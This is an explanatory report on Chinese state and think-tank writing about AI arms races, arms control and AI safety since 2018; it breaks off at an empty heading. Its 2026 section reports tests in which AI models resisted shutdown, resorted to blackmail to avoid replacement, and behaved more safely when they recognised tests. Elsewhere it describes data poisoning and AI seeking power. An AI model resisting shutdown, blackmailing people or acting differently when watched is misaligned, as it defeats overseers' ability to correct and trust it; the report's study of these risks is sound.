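# Chinese government and think-tank reports on AI arms races and arms control since 2018

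## Who writes these reports, and how much weight does each carry?

Since 2018 Chinese ministries, state research institutes and university centres have published reports warning that international competition in artificial intelligence (AI) could become an arms race. Some of their authors also call for international limits on military AI. The reports differ widely in authority. A few state the position of the whole Chinese government, while others are the work of an institute's project team or a single professor. Foreign journalists have long tended to quote the most convenient Chinese source rather than the most authoritative one, as The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) complained. It is easy to make the same mistake with reports on AI.

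An arms race is when two or more states build up military capability in reaction to one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons in the Cold War. A technology race is a competition for the lead in a technology, which may or may not include weapons. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing meant a technology race when they wrote in 2018 that China was in a race of "two giants" with the United States. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises their evidence as counts of research papers, patents, companies, talent and venture capital. The two races can overlap, because the software in a consumer drone or a face-recognition camera often differs little from what police and armies use.

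Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which has since collapsed, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. A confidence-building measure, such as notifying other states before a missile test, lowers mistrust without limiting any weapon. China has given such notices voluntarily, and Mokry (2025), in *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, notes that Chinese commentators present them as a way of building trust. Diplomats often use "arms control" to include confidence-building measures, so a call for arms control of AI could mean a ban or only a hotline.

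### The order of authority

The Chinese government works under the Communist Party. The premier chairs the government's cabinet, the State Council, which includes the ministry heads. The think tank CSIS describes the party and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as separate branches of power alongside it. According to the Hoover Institution's *Chinese Influence Operations Bureaucracy*, the party's Politburo Standing Committee makes the final decisions on policy.

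Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, ranks Chinese statements by the issuing body's place in the hierarchy, according to The China Project. By this rule, a piece signed by one scholar ranks below anything that a committee produced or approved. Miller devised the rule for the press, but it works for reports too. The table applies it, though the order of the lower rows is a matter of judgement.

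| Author | Who directs it | Main readers | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council Information Office | The party's Central Propaganda Department | Foreign governments and publics | None in law, but it speaks for the whole government |
| Foreign Ministry | The State Council, under party leadership | Other governments, UN meetings | A political commitment; only a treaty binds China |
| CAICT, a telecoms and digital policy institute | The industry ministry | Officials and companies | None; it advises |
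| CICIR, an international relations institute | The Ministry of State Security | Officials, and the public through state media | None; it advises and explains |
| China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Formally non-governmental, under Foreign Ministry supervision | Arms control experts at home and abroad | None |
| PLA scholars | The Central Military Commission, through the military academies | Officers and defence planners | None, unless the commission adopts their ideas |
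| University centres, such as Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Public universities | Officials, scholars, foreign counterparts | None |

The State Council Information Office is formally a cabinet press office, but in 2014 the Central Propaganda Department absorbed the party body behind it. Sinopsis' *Xi’s centralisation of external propaganda* shows that the office has since been a "nameplate", a title under which party propaganda officials act for the government. The party created it in 1991 to improve China's image abroad after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, according to Lingua Sinica's *State Council Information Office*. It published its first white paper, on human rights, that year. South China Morning Post's *White papers* quotes a Beijing law professor who calls such papers formal statements of the government's opinion. The arms control white paper of November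 2025 is one of these. Mokry stresses that white papers are also advocacy and always have a messaging function, often for readers abroad. They are the best evidence of what the government wants other states to believe about its policy, but they don't establish what the armed forces will do.

The Foreign Ministry writes position papers, usually for a particular international meeting, and its diplomats negotiate. In May 2024 it held official talks on AI with the United States in Geneva. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe an American team with strong technical expertise and a Chinese team made up more of foreign affairs specialists, and the talks stalled. The position papers show other governments what China will argue for, but the ministry does not command the PLA, so it cannot by itself ensure restraint in the weapons it writes about.

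At the next level down, the term "white paper" no longer carries its official meaning. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* identifies CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT's September 2018 white paper includes a much-quoted clause against an AI arms race. The English version, *Translation* (2019), comes from DigiChina, a Stanford-hosted project that translates Chinese technology policy. In it, the writers call themselves "the project team" and offer suggestions. CAICT co-wrote its *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with the research academy of the online retailer JD.

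The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is under the same ministry, compiled another white paper (CESI 2018) with guidance from the national standards agency. Its American translators introduced it as "government-issued", but according to its preface, the paper was meant to share research results and practical experience with people in the industry. CAICT is still important. CNAS calls it influential, and a ministry's own institute can reach officials more easily than an outside critic can. Its arms race clause is advice from inside the system, which the government may accept or reject.

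CICIR, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. CICIR's arms control specialist, Guo Xiaobing, explained the 2025 white paper in an interview with national radio. His institute's tie to the ministry suggests that he knows official thinking well, but his remarks in an interview are not official policy.

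The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association is useful largely because it can meet foreign experts without committing the Foreign Ministry to anything. The weight of PLA scholars' writing is harder to judge. Their academies rank high because they answer to the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party commands the armed forces. But a signed article by one of their researchers is part of a debate among officers about how to fight, and another officer may contradict it the next month.

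University centres rank last under Miller's rule, but some of their members are very well connected. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, was the first head of the Tsinghua centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists her among the key figures behind China's AI safety association, along with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council. Fu holds no office that would let her commit China to what she writes on military AI, but foreign governments rightly read her work anyway.

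### How far experts may go

Chinese officials often leave their main concepts vague and let experts fill them in, which Mokry regards as a common feature of Chinese foreign policy. The commentary on the 2025 white paper is a good example. The white paper blames "a certain country", while commentators explicitly blamed American missile defence and alliances for destroying the strategic balance. They also justified the paper's new chapter on emerging technologies with lessons from recent wars, citing drones, cyberattacks and the Starlink satellites, which gave the chapter a more operational meaning than it had in the official text.

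An expert may go further in private. CNAS, drawing on its researcher's meetings in Beijing, reports that a senior scholar from a PLA think tank supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics at a closed roundtable there in 2018. This shows that a military scholar could hold that view and share it with a foreigner, but it was one man's view and doesn't establish a PLA position.

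This freedom has limits. *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011), testimony from the Philadelphia research institute FPRI, describes propaganda officials with the authority to coordinate with the policy experts who speak most to foreigners. The testimony is old, but the party has since tightened its hold on external propaganda. A bold remark by a well-known professor may be his own opinion or a line that officials wanted foreigners to hear, and an outsider can seldom tell which. In an interview with The China Project, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss suggested a more modest use for unofficial commentary, which is to get a sense of the bounds of acceptable debate.

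Experts' ideas can also reach the top leadership. Academics fill many of the government's advisory bodies, and Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argues that senior scientists often have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the United States. In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, issued ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Sheehan classes the norms as soft law from a single ministry, so they did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi Jinping, China's president and party leader, gave the call the top leadership's backing by repeating it in almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative.

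Experts have also changed binding rules. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft regulation on generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate. According to Singer and Sheehan, scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Both episodes concern civilian policy, and it is much harder to establish whether professors have similar influence on military plans.

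### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose how to render it. English speakers who work on AI tend to use "safety" for preventing accidents and loss of control, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to a state. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning open. CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) uses "security" in doubtful cases.

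CAICT's 2018 paper shows why neither "safety" nor "security" quite fits as a translation. DigiChina's translators used "security" in the title. The paper covers opaque algorithms, biased data, unemployment, and dangers to China's military and political system. It also covers the use of AI to censor information and monitor public opinion. Some of this is what English readers would expect from a paper on "AI safety", but Western safety researchers would call a good deal of it surveillance.

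Analysts disagree about how much of the official concern with AI *anquan* is about political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that political control comes first. It cites the internet regulator's standards, which require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update those questions every month. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 helped draft the standards.

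Sheehan reads a higher-level document the other way. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for oversight of AI *anquan*. The call appears near passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while AI-generated content is covered in another section. Sheehan infers that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he finds the exact risks unclear. The two readings are compatible because they concern different documents with different purposes. But the context of a Chinese proposal for cooperation on AI *anquan* needs the same check before anyone treats the proposal as agreement with Western concerns about accidents or runaway systems.

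### The 2017 plan

The text with the most practical force, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), came before the warnings. The State Council issued it in July 2017 and, in a covering notice, told all provincial governments and ministries to implement it carefully. The legal database China Justice Observer lists it as government policy, valid nationwide, in *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017). The plan is not a statute, but officials acted on it. The science ministry coordinated the work, and provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and paid subsidies, as Singer and Sheehan recount. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, although a plan published in July can explain only part of that rise.

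DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) sets out three steps for China: keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The drafters used the language of a technology race, calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and saying they wanted China to have the first-mover advantage.

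Most of the plan concerns research, factories, hospitals, schools and cities, but a section on military-civilian integration covers military use. In it, the State Council asked for AI to support command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment. It also asked for civilian and military users to share technology with each other, and for civilian researchers to join major defence projects. The goals for 2025 and 2030 also list national defence among the fields where AI is to be used.

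The drafters listed lost jobs, violations of privacy, and challenges to international relations and norms among the risks. They promised to take an active part in the global governance of AI and to deepen cooperation on international rules. As CNAS noted, they did not mention arms races. They also proposed no limits on weapons and did not discuss how other armed forces might respond if China carried out the military section. Fourteen months later, CAICT's project team raised the danger of an arms race, but its paper was not binding on officials, and the State Council's instruction to bring AI quickly into national defence remained in force.

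## What did the 2018 CAICT white paper warn of, and have later state reports repeated it?

CAICT's white paper of September 2018 warns of an arms race, which the 2017 plan did not, but only in part of one sentence. It gives far more room to software flaws, privacy, unemployment and China's dependence on foreign technology. It also treats AI as a tool for keeping public order.

In DigiChina's translation, the 2018 CAICT white paper divides AI security into three tasks: reducing the dangers that come from immature technology and malicious use, using AI more widely in cybersecurity and public safety, and building a management system under which AI can develop steadily. By this definition, better systems for monitoring the public and safer self-driving cars both count as progress in AI security.

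The team presented its subject as an old concern, starting with the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented in 1942. It then turned to the 23 Asilomar Principles, which AI researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017 and which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk supported.

### Six kinds of risk

Four of the six kinds of risk concern computer systems and what passes through them:

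- Network risks include flaws and hidden backdoors in the software frameworks that developers use to build AI, and attackers' use of AI against networks.
- Data risks are biased training data, tampering and leaks of private information.
- Algorithm risks come from errors in design and from "black boxes", systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can inspect.
- Information risks come from the use of AI to spread content, and from the content that smart products carry.

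The other two kinds of risk, to society and to national security, come from the spread of AI into the ordinary economy. The team expected that as AI spread, problems in computer networks would affect society, business and national politics more directly. For society, it listed the risks of lasting unemployment as AI replaces whole types of job, damage to ethics and morality, and physical injury.

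The last risk on the list is national security, which the team defined as danger to China's military security and political system from the use of AI in military operations, public opinion and other fields. This definition covers military AI only as a threat to China. It leaves out how other countries might react to Chinese weapons, so a Chinese officer could accept it and still conclude that the PLA needed more AI.

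### Censorship as a security application

The white paper has a matching list of six ways to use AI for security. Network protection means detecting intrusions and malicious software. Data management means classifying sensitive data and preventing and tracing leaks. "Smart security" means systems that raise an alarm before an incident, whereas older ones only recorded it. The white paper also calls for using AI to help lenders judge credit and officials regulate financial transactions.

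The remaining two applications are censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. AI would help human censors review large volumes of "harmful" online content quickly. It would also help the state monitor opinion online, which the team linked to better "social governance" and to national security. Although the team saw AI as a remedy when the state uses it to monitor opinion, it also warned that AI could disturb opinion in ways that threaten the political system.

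In its advice on industry, the 2018 white paper asked AI companies to work with public security companies on surveillance, data investigation and "public opinion management". CAICT was also building such tools. Its *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (AI data security white paper), published in August 2019, reports that the institute's own system for detecting pornography, terrorist material and violence was more than 97% accurate and 110 times as fast as traditional methods. Because CAICT develops content filters for the state, it has a professional interest in describing them as security.

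### Eight groups of advice

The final chapter contains eight groups of recommendations. The table gives the main requests in each.

| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| 1. Independent innovation | Develop chips, sensors and basic algorithms at home; import and absorb foreign technology; do more security research |
| 2. Laws and ethics | Pass a personal information law; settle who is liable when AI causes harm; write ethical norms for AI research |
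| 3. Supervision | Improve coordination between government departments; run trials in fields such as self-driving cars; hold companies responsible for their data |
| 4. Standards and assessment | Write security standards; build shared test libraries, testing tools and a certification service |
| 5. Industry cooperation | Bring AI companies together with cybersecurity and public security companies |
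| 6. Training | Add AI degrees; recruit abroad and acquire foreign teams; retrain workers |
| 7. International exchange | Set up research centres abroad; join the work of standards bodies; start a dialogue between major governments |
| 8. Public education | Teach people about privacy and AI-assisted fraud; reduce public anxiety about accidents |

Much of this is specific enough for an official to act on. The team called for a Personal Information Protection Law, pointed to the European Union's data protection regulation as a model, and listed what the law should cover. China adopted a law of that name in 2021. The team also proposed that universities cut enrolment in subjects whose graduates AI might replace, to prevent what it called "graduation into unemployment".

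Independent innovation comes first in the list. The white paper describes China's AI industry as an inverted triangle, with many applications resting on weak foundations, and calls on the country to end the foreign "stranglehold" on basic technologies. Chinese organisations were still to import foreign technology, absorb it and improve on it while developing their own. The chapter's introduction also calls for China to take the strategic initiative in international competition over AI. This is the language of a technology race, and it takes up far more of the chapter than the warning against an arms race.

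### The arms race clause

The warning appears in the second group, in a paragraph on ethics. Under government guidance, universities, research institutes and companies were to set up bodies to study AI ethics and write norms constraining the goals of AI research and the behaviour of people who design and develop AI systems. The next sentence lists the team's general aims: to strengthen the ethics of algorithms, bring AI closer to human values, "avoid an AI arms race between countries", share the resulting prosperity across society, and advance the healthy development of humanity.

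The 2018 white paper does not explain what it means by an AI arms race or who was taking part in one. Its sentence on the subject gives officials a goal but no steps for reaching it. The paper names no weapon that states should give up, and it proposes no treaty or way of checking what other armies were doing. The norms in the paragraph would apply to researchers and developers, though an arms race depends on decisions by governments and armed forces.

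The wording probably comes from abroad. Three of the aims closely follow the Asilomar Principles, whose supporters wanted AI systems to align with human values and the prosperity AI creates to be shared broadly. They also opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The white paper cites the principles in its opening chapter but does not credit them in the paragraph on ethics. The borrowing is therefore an inference, but three matches in one sentence are unlikely to be a coincidence.

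If the team did borrow the clause, it dropped the reference to lethal autonomous weapons. The Asilomar version covers only those weapons, while CAICT's covers all AI and could apply to autonomous drones, cyberattacks or command software. On a loose reading, it could even cover the competition for chips and researchers, and the team's first recommendation would then help cause what it wanted to avoid. A stricter reading removes the contradiction, because a country can try to lead in a technology while accepting limits on weapons. The team did not say which reading it intended.

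In the seventh group of recommendations, on international exchange, the team asked the governments of the world's major countries to set up a mechanism for exchange and dialogue on AI development. These governments were to look for cooperation amid competition, agree on ethical standards that the international community would generally observe, and prevent malicious uses of AI. The team did not mention armed forces or weapons in this passage or ask for limits on weapons, though such a dialogue could become a confidence-building measure if it took up military AI.

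Most of the advice on exchange concerns technical work. The team wanted joint research on systems that fail on unfamiliar inputs, and Chinese participation in international standards for privacy, liability and trustworthy AI. It also wanted international research to help AI move from specialised abilities towards general intelligence. The team would have had reason to hesitate over this last goal if its main worry had been a dangerous race. CAICT became more cautious about the goal three years later.

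### How the clause reached American readers

Gregory Allen's CNAS paper brought the arms race clause to the attention of American policymakers. It appeared on 6 February 2019, about two weeks before DigiChina published its translated excerpts, so many of Allen's readers saw the clause before they could read the surrounding paragraph in English.

In Allen's account, CAICT called on the Chinese government to avoid AI arms races. He used the clause to support a broader claim that Chinese officials and government reports had begun to express concern about arms races, and to raise the need for new norms and possibly arms control, in several diplomatic forums. He quotes the clause accurately, but it comes from a list of domestic recommendations, not from a diplomatic forum. Allen also did not mention that the clause was one item in a sentence about ethics, or that CAICT had proposed nothing to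 put it into effect. A reader in Washington could easily have concluded that a Chinese state institute had made preventing an arms race one of its main demands.

His claim about "government reports" also has little support, because the CAICT paper is the only Chinese report he quotes on arms races. His stronger evidence comes from conversations with diplomats and military scholars, several of whom raised the dangers of military AI unprompted by any white paper. He also cites a speech at Davos in January 2019 by Jack Ma, the chairman of the online retailer Alibaba, who feared that competition over AI could lead to war. This evidence supports the view that the worry was circulating among the Chinese elite in 2018, but it adds little to the authority of CAICT's clause.

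According to Allen's endnotes, CAICT's white paper includes a section summarising *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report he wrote with Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2017. He mentions this to show how closely Chinese institutions read American work, and he urges Americans to read Chinese work as closely. The summary also means that the Chinese authors were not an independent source. They had read an American analysis of AI and war, and probably the Asilomar text, before they wrote the sentence that Allen presented to Americans as a sign of Chinese thinking. The sentence still shows that an institute under a Chinese ministry was willing to publish the idea, but it is poor evidence that the institute reached it by analysing Chinese strategy.

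### Fu Ying's speech

CNAS pairs the CAICT clause with a keynote speech that Fu Ying gave on 15 July 2018 at a large international relations conference in China. Fu was then vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, the Chinese legislature. According to Allen, she said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI posed a threat to mankind. She wanted countries to cooperate to prevent it, and said China was interested in a leading role in writing the norms.

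Fu's remarks differ from CAICT's clause because, in the words Allen quotes, she spoke of a danger from the technology to everyone and did not use the term "arms race". Her remarks could reflect a fear of autonomous weapons or, equally well, of uncontrollable machines. Allen says she depicted a shared threat to international security. That reading is reasonable given her career in diplomacy, but it is narrower than her quoted words require.

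The speech was part of a wider discussion of AI. Lora Saalman, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, spoke at Tsinghua University's conferences that month, and three of her four panels dealt with AI. In the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum*, she observed that the debates were more than academic because people such as Fu chaired them. Technical, political and economic experts on the panels discussed AI's place in national development plans and its dangers.

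In 2018 Fu had talked about preventing a threat, but she later accepted that states would put AI into weapons and asked how they could manage the result. In another speech at Tsinghua, according to a transcript quoted by Sarah Zheng in the South China Morning Post, she said that experts considered the weaponisation of AI inevitable and that countries therefore needed "an appropriate governance path". She wanted China and the United States to build a global system for governing AI together. Her later position is closer to a practical agenda for arms control than anything in the CAICT paper.

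### What the 2019 reports kept

CAICT returned to AI security within a year, in its August 2019 white paper on data. At the start, the paper recalls CAICT's 2018 scheme, including the challenges that AI poses to the country's political, military and social security. The chapter on risks that follows doesn't warn of an arms race, but its discussion of data poisoning includes a passage on autonomous weapons.

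Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which an AI system learns. CAICT describes two ways to do it. An attacker can slip disguised samples into the training data, so that the system misjudges what is harmful and, for instance, accepts a malicious program as safe. Or an attacker can exploit user feedback to a system already in operation, gradually teaching it to make mistakes. In a self-driving car, this could cause a crash. CAICT also wrote that disguised information could induce autonomous weapons to activate or attack, with devastating consequences.

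In this scenario, an enemy, or anyone with access to the data, could make a state's own weapon start shooting. A government that cannot protect its weapons from such attacks has a reason not to field them, but the CAICT white paper did not make this argument. It used the example to show why data integrity matters, then moved on to the next type of attack.

The team also returned to the Asilomar Principles in 2019, in a survey of ethical norms. This time it cited people's right to access and control their own data, and the demand that AI should not curtail their freedom. This was a natural choice for a paper about data, but the survey did not mention the principle on arms races. The recommendations have seven headings, from ethics and legislation to technical tools and training, but no longer include the 2018 heading on international exchange. The paper now treats the international theme mostly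 as rivalry. The team described AI as a field in which major countries were competing for scientific and technological dominance, and it treated an American law on access to data stored overseas as a threat to China's network sovereignty.

The 2018 CAICT white paper acknowledged that China had concentrated on using AI for security, such as surveillance and filtering, while research into preventing AI's own data risks lagged behind. The paper's definition of AI security included both.

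A national committee on information security standards produced another white paper in 2019. CSET's translation is dated October 2019, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute posted the paper on its website on 1 November. SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the paper was officially released on 27 December at one of the committee's meetings. According to SESEC, 29 companies and institutions took part in writing it, including Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba.

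This paper opens with Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo in October 2018, a month after the CAICT paper, that officials should assess the potential risks of AI, guard against them, and keep AI secure, reliable and controllable. It lists national security first among the risks that had attracted wide attention, ahead of ethics, cybersecurity, personal safety and privacy. However, it is limited mainly to "the security of AI itself", a scope that largely excludes what states might do to one another with AI that works as intended. The preface does not mention an arms race. The recommendations concern a framework of technical standards, and the appendices list existing Chinese standards and examples of good practice from Chinese companies and IBM.

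The standards committee went further than CAICT had on loss of control. In a 2019 document, it worried that unexpected abilities could emerge in AI systems and make black boxes even harder to understand, and that autonomous algorithms might begin to improve themselves. Western safety researchers had discussed self-improving AI for years. The document shows that the idea had also reached the Chinese engineers and officials who write the rules for industry, well before ChatGPT made it a common topic.

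### CAICT turns to companies

CAICT next produced guidance for business. *人工智能安全框架* ("AI Security Framework"; 魏, 魏 and colleagues, 2020) offered companies a step-by-step way to strengthen their defences and choose technical protections. CAICT wrote it under the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau, with help from Baidu, Tencent and the security company 360. The preface again describes AI as a way for countries to gain the initiative in global competition, and names dangers in infrastructure, research and development, and applications.

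CAICT's 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI also centers on technical methods, such as federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out an individual's record. According to CSET's summary, the paper's policy advice is to pass more Chinese legislation, develop commercial insurance for AI, and take a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. The summary lists no proposals for arms control.

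In 2018 CAICT wanted international research to speed the move towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but by 2021 it thought researchers should be careful with AGI. This change came from a concern about the technology that would apply even if only one country were developing AI.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, contains the clearest pre-2026 statement on loss of control. It puts Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of the previous year into more practical terms, and separates risks inherent in AI, such as weak algorithms and poor data, from risks in its use. The framework warns that AI could make it much easier for people without expert training to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also describes a future in which AI systems acquire resources on their own, copy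 themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans.

Neither warning describes an arms race. The weapons passage concerns misuse by criminals or terrorists, who could get help that was previously unavailable to them, and the loss-of-control passage concerns danger from the AI system itself. The list does include an item on relations between states, but it is about supply chains and countries that use export restrictions to block others' development. The "stranglehold" of 2018 therefore reappears as an official category of AI risk, but the list does not include an arms race.

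The framework is non-binding guidance. It recommends that authorities classify AI systems by risk level, improve the tracing of AI services and products, and prepare for emergencies. Separate guidelines cover developers, service providers and users. Version 2.0 (September 2025) made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. It kept the concern about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and again did not list an arms race between states as a risk.

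### CAICT in 2026

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), a research report on AI security governance, gives the institute's most detailed account of loss of control so far. CAICT warns that models may make poor judgments, fail to follow human values, or even escape control, and supports this with experiments from 2025. In tests by the American group Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 trials despite instructions to allow it. In up to 84% of runs of a fictional scenario designed by Anthropic, its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. CAICT also cites a study in which large reasoning models behaved more safely when they recognised that they were being tested.

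The 2018 white paper used "secure and controllable" technology largely to mean that China, rather than foreign suppliers, would hold the key technologies. Under "controllable ecology", it called for more research at the bottlenecks of China's AI industry. In 2026 CAICT used the word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", for AI that people can no longer direct. The phrase "controllable AI" in an older Chinese report therefore does not necessarily express a fear of losing control of AI in this later sense.

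In response to this concern, CAICT advises companies to decide, before developing a model, which risks they will not accept. It also advises them to assess risk at each stage of a project, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and keep checking them after release. For models that may hide what they can do, it recommends three kinds of test. Testers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it cannot behave well only when tested. They can disguise a dangerous task as an ordinary one to check for hidden abilities in fields such as chemistry and biology. They can also monitor the model's written reasoning alongside its answers. All three methods come from Western laboratories and research groups, which CAICT credits by name.

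The institute describes, and evidently approves of, a worldwide shift in AI governance from large, general risks to practical ones that hold back industry. Its chapter of case studies covers finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecoms, and has no section on defence. A passage on management mentions biological and chemical weapons as an example of a harm whose probability a company can hardly calculate.

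The report discusses the United States mainly as a regulator. Among American policies, it lists the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, which makes more than 90 recommendations. CAICT says the plan aims to speed up innovation, but does not treat its title as evidence of an arms race. The report then turns to new laws in California.

The other half of the 2018 advice, to pursue international dialogue, has fared better. The 2026 report records many examples, including a new UN scientific panel on AI, a global dialogue on AI governance, and Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. At meetings in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, Chinese and Western scientists called for joint action against catastrophic risks and for red lines on how AI systems may behave. CAICT presents these talks as part of the governance of AI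 safety and does not connect them with limits on military AI.

The arms race warning is missing from CAICT's account of AI risks in both 2019 and 2026. CAICT's list of the earlier studies behind the 2026 report begins with the 2021 paper on trustworthy AI and omits the 2018 white paper. There is no sign that anyone ordered the warning removed. It was probably left out because CAICT answers to the industry ministry and increasingly writes for companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which it thanks for helping with the 2026 report. These companies can test a model before releasing it, but neither they nor the ministry can negotiate weapons limits with the United States.

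## How do Chinese analysts think military AI could start an arms race or a war?

CAICT warned against an AI arms race without explaining how one would begin. Chinese scholars of international relations have been more specific. In Saalman (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Jiang Tianjiao and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai traced the steps by which military AI could lead to an arms race or a war. The volume collects essays from a workshop on AI and nuclear risk that CICIR and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held in Beijing in September 2018, the month of CAICT's white paper.

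Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to enter an arms race. Cai's *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* divides it into crisis stability and arms race stability. The distinction is useful because AI could damage one without the other. For example, a clash between two drones could start a war without an arms race before it, or two states could race for decades without fighting.

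### Force without casualties

Jiang thinks the suffering of the two world wars made governments reluctant to fight. If cheap, mass-produced machines replace soldiers, an attacking government no longer has to risk its own people's lives. The political taboo against starting a war then weakens, and arms makers profit more from the fighting. Cai adds that leaders who expect no casualties face less public pressure at home, so they may use force over problems that diplomats could have solved. According to CNAS, a Chinese official told Gregory Allen in 2018 that AI "will lower the threshold of military action".

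The argument is plausible, but AI plays a smaller part in it than Jiang and Cai suggest. Remote control already takes the crew out of danger, so AI mainly lets a government send more machines than it has trained operators to fly. An attack still kills people on the other side, and their government may retaliate against cities or bases. A leader who foresees that has a reason to hold back. Jiang supports his claim about costs with American writing on drones, but he gives no example of a government that went to war because its own soldiers were safe.

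### A clash that begins with a drone

The official also worried about misunderstanding. *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* (Vincent, 2019), an article on the technology news site The Verge, reports the scenario as Allen retold it. One side sends a drone into contested airspace and thinks little of it because no one is on board. The other side shoots it down for the same reason. Neither knows what the other meant to signal, because states have no agreed rules for interpreting what such machines do.

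Allen's account stops well short of a war, but others have suggested how the situation could escalate. Vincent asked how troops would interpret a warning shot from a drone, since they could not know whether a human commander had ordered it. Cai described a reconnaissance drone that crashes or explodes because of hackers or electromagnetic interference, and a target country that mistakes the malfunction for an attack. The table combines these ideas into one example, with a warship as the target. Its last two steps extend the scenario by applying Chinese arguments about the speed of AI.

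| Step | What AI changes | Where a human could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A commander sends an armed drone into airspace that both states claim | The drone needs no crew and little steering, so the flight seems a minor matter | The commander can keep it away or send it unarmed |
| 2. Interference turns the drone towards a warship, and it fires a warning shot | Software chooses the response, perhaps without an order from anyone | An operator can take over, if the radio link still works |
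| 3. The ship's officers try to work out what the shot means | They cannot tell an automatic response from a commander's decision | The captain can wait, or have superiors contact the other side |
| 4. The ship shoots the drone down | An automatic defence system may fire within seconds | The captain can require a person's approval before it fires |
| 5. Other drones fire at the ship and kill sailors | The drones respond together before their commander has a report | The commander can forbid return fire in advance |
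| 6. Both governments prepare larger strikes | Software recommends targets quickly, possibly from faulty data | Leaders can find out whether anyone ordered the first shot |

Until the fifth step, both governments can write off the loss of a machine. One incident suggests that they often would. In March 2023, two Russian jets flew alongside an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea for 30 to 40 minutes. One dumped fuel in front of it, and one then hit its propeller, forcing it to crash. Becca Wasser, an analyst quoted in *Russia's Downing of US Drone Sparks Fears of Escalation* (Mitchell and Dress, 2023), thought that the lack of a crew could keep tensions from escalating. By contrast, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001, the Chinese pilot died and a diplomatic crisis followed.

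The lack of a crew therefore makes a government more willing to shoot, as the official feared, but it also gives the other government less reason to retaliate. The Black Sea case doesn't test the rest of his scenario, because nobody had to ask whether software had chosen the drone's actions. The Russian pilots also took more than half an hour, whereas a clash between automatic systems might leave officers only seconds.

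Several of the stopping points depend on preparations before the crisis. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, proposes a channel that Chinese and American officials would use only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, leaving the question of blame for later. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, would have them quickly exchange a few facts, such as the time of the incident, signs of faked signals and what each side had done to contain it. This would help at the third and sixth steps if the other side answered. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, points out that Chinese officials did not take calls from the American defence secretary during the spy balloon incident of 2023.

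### Faster than commanders can follow

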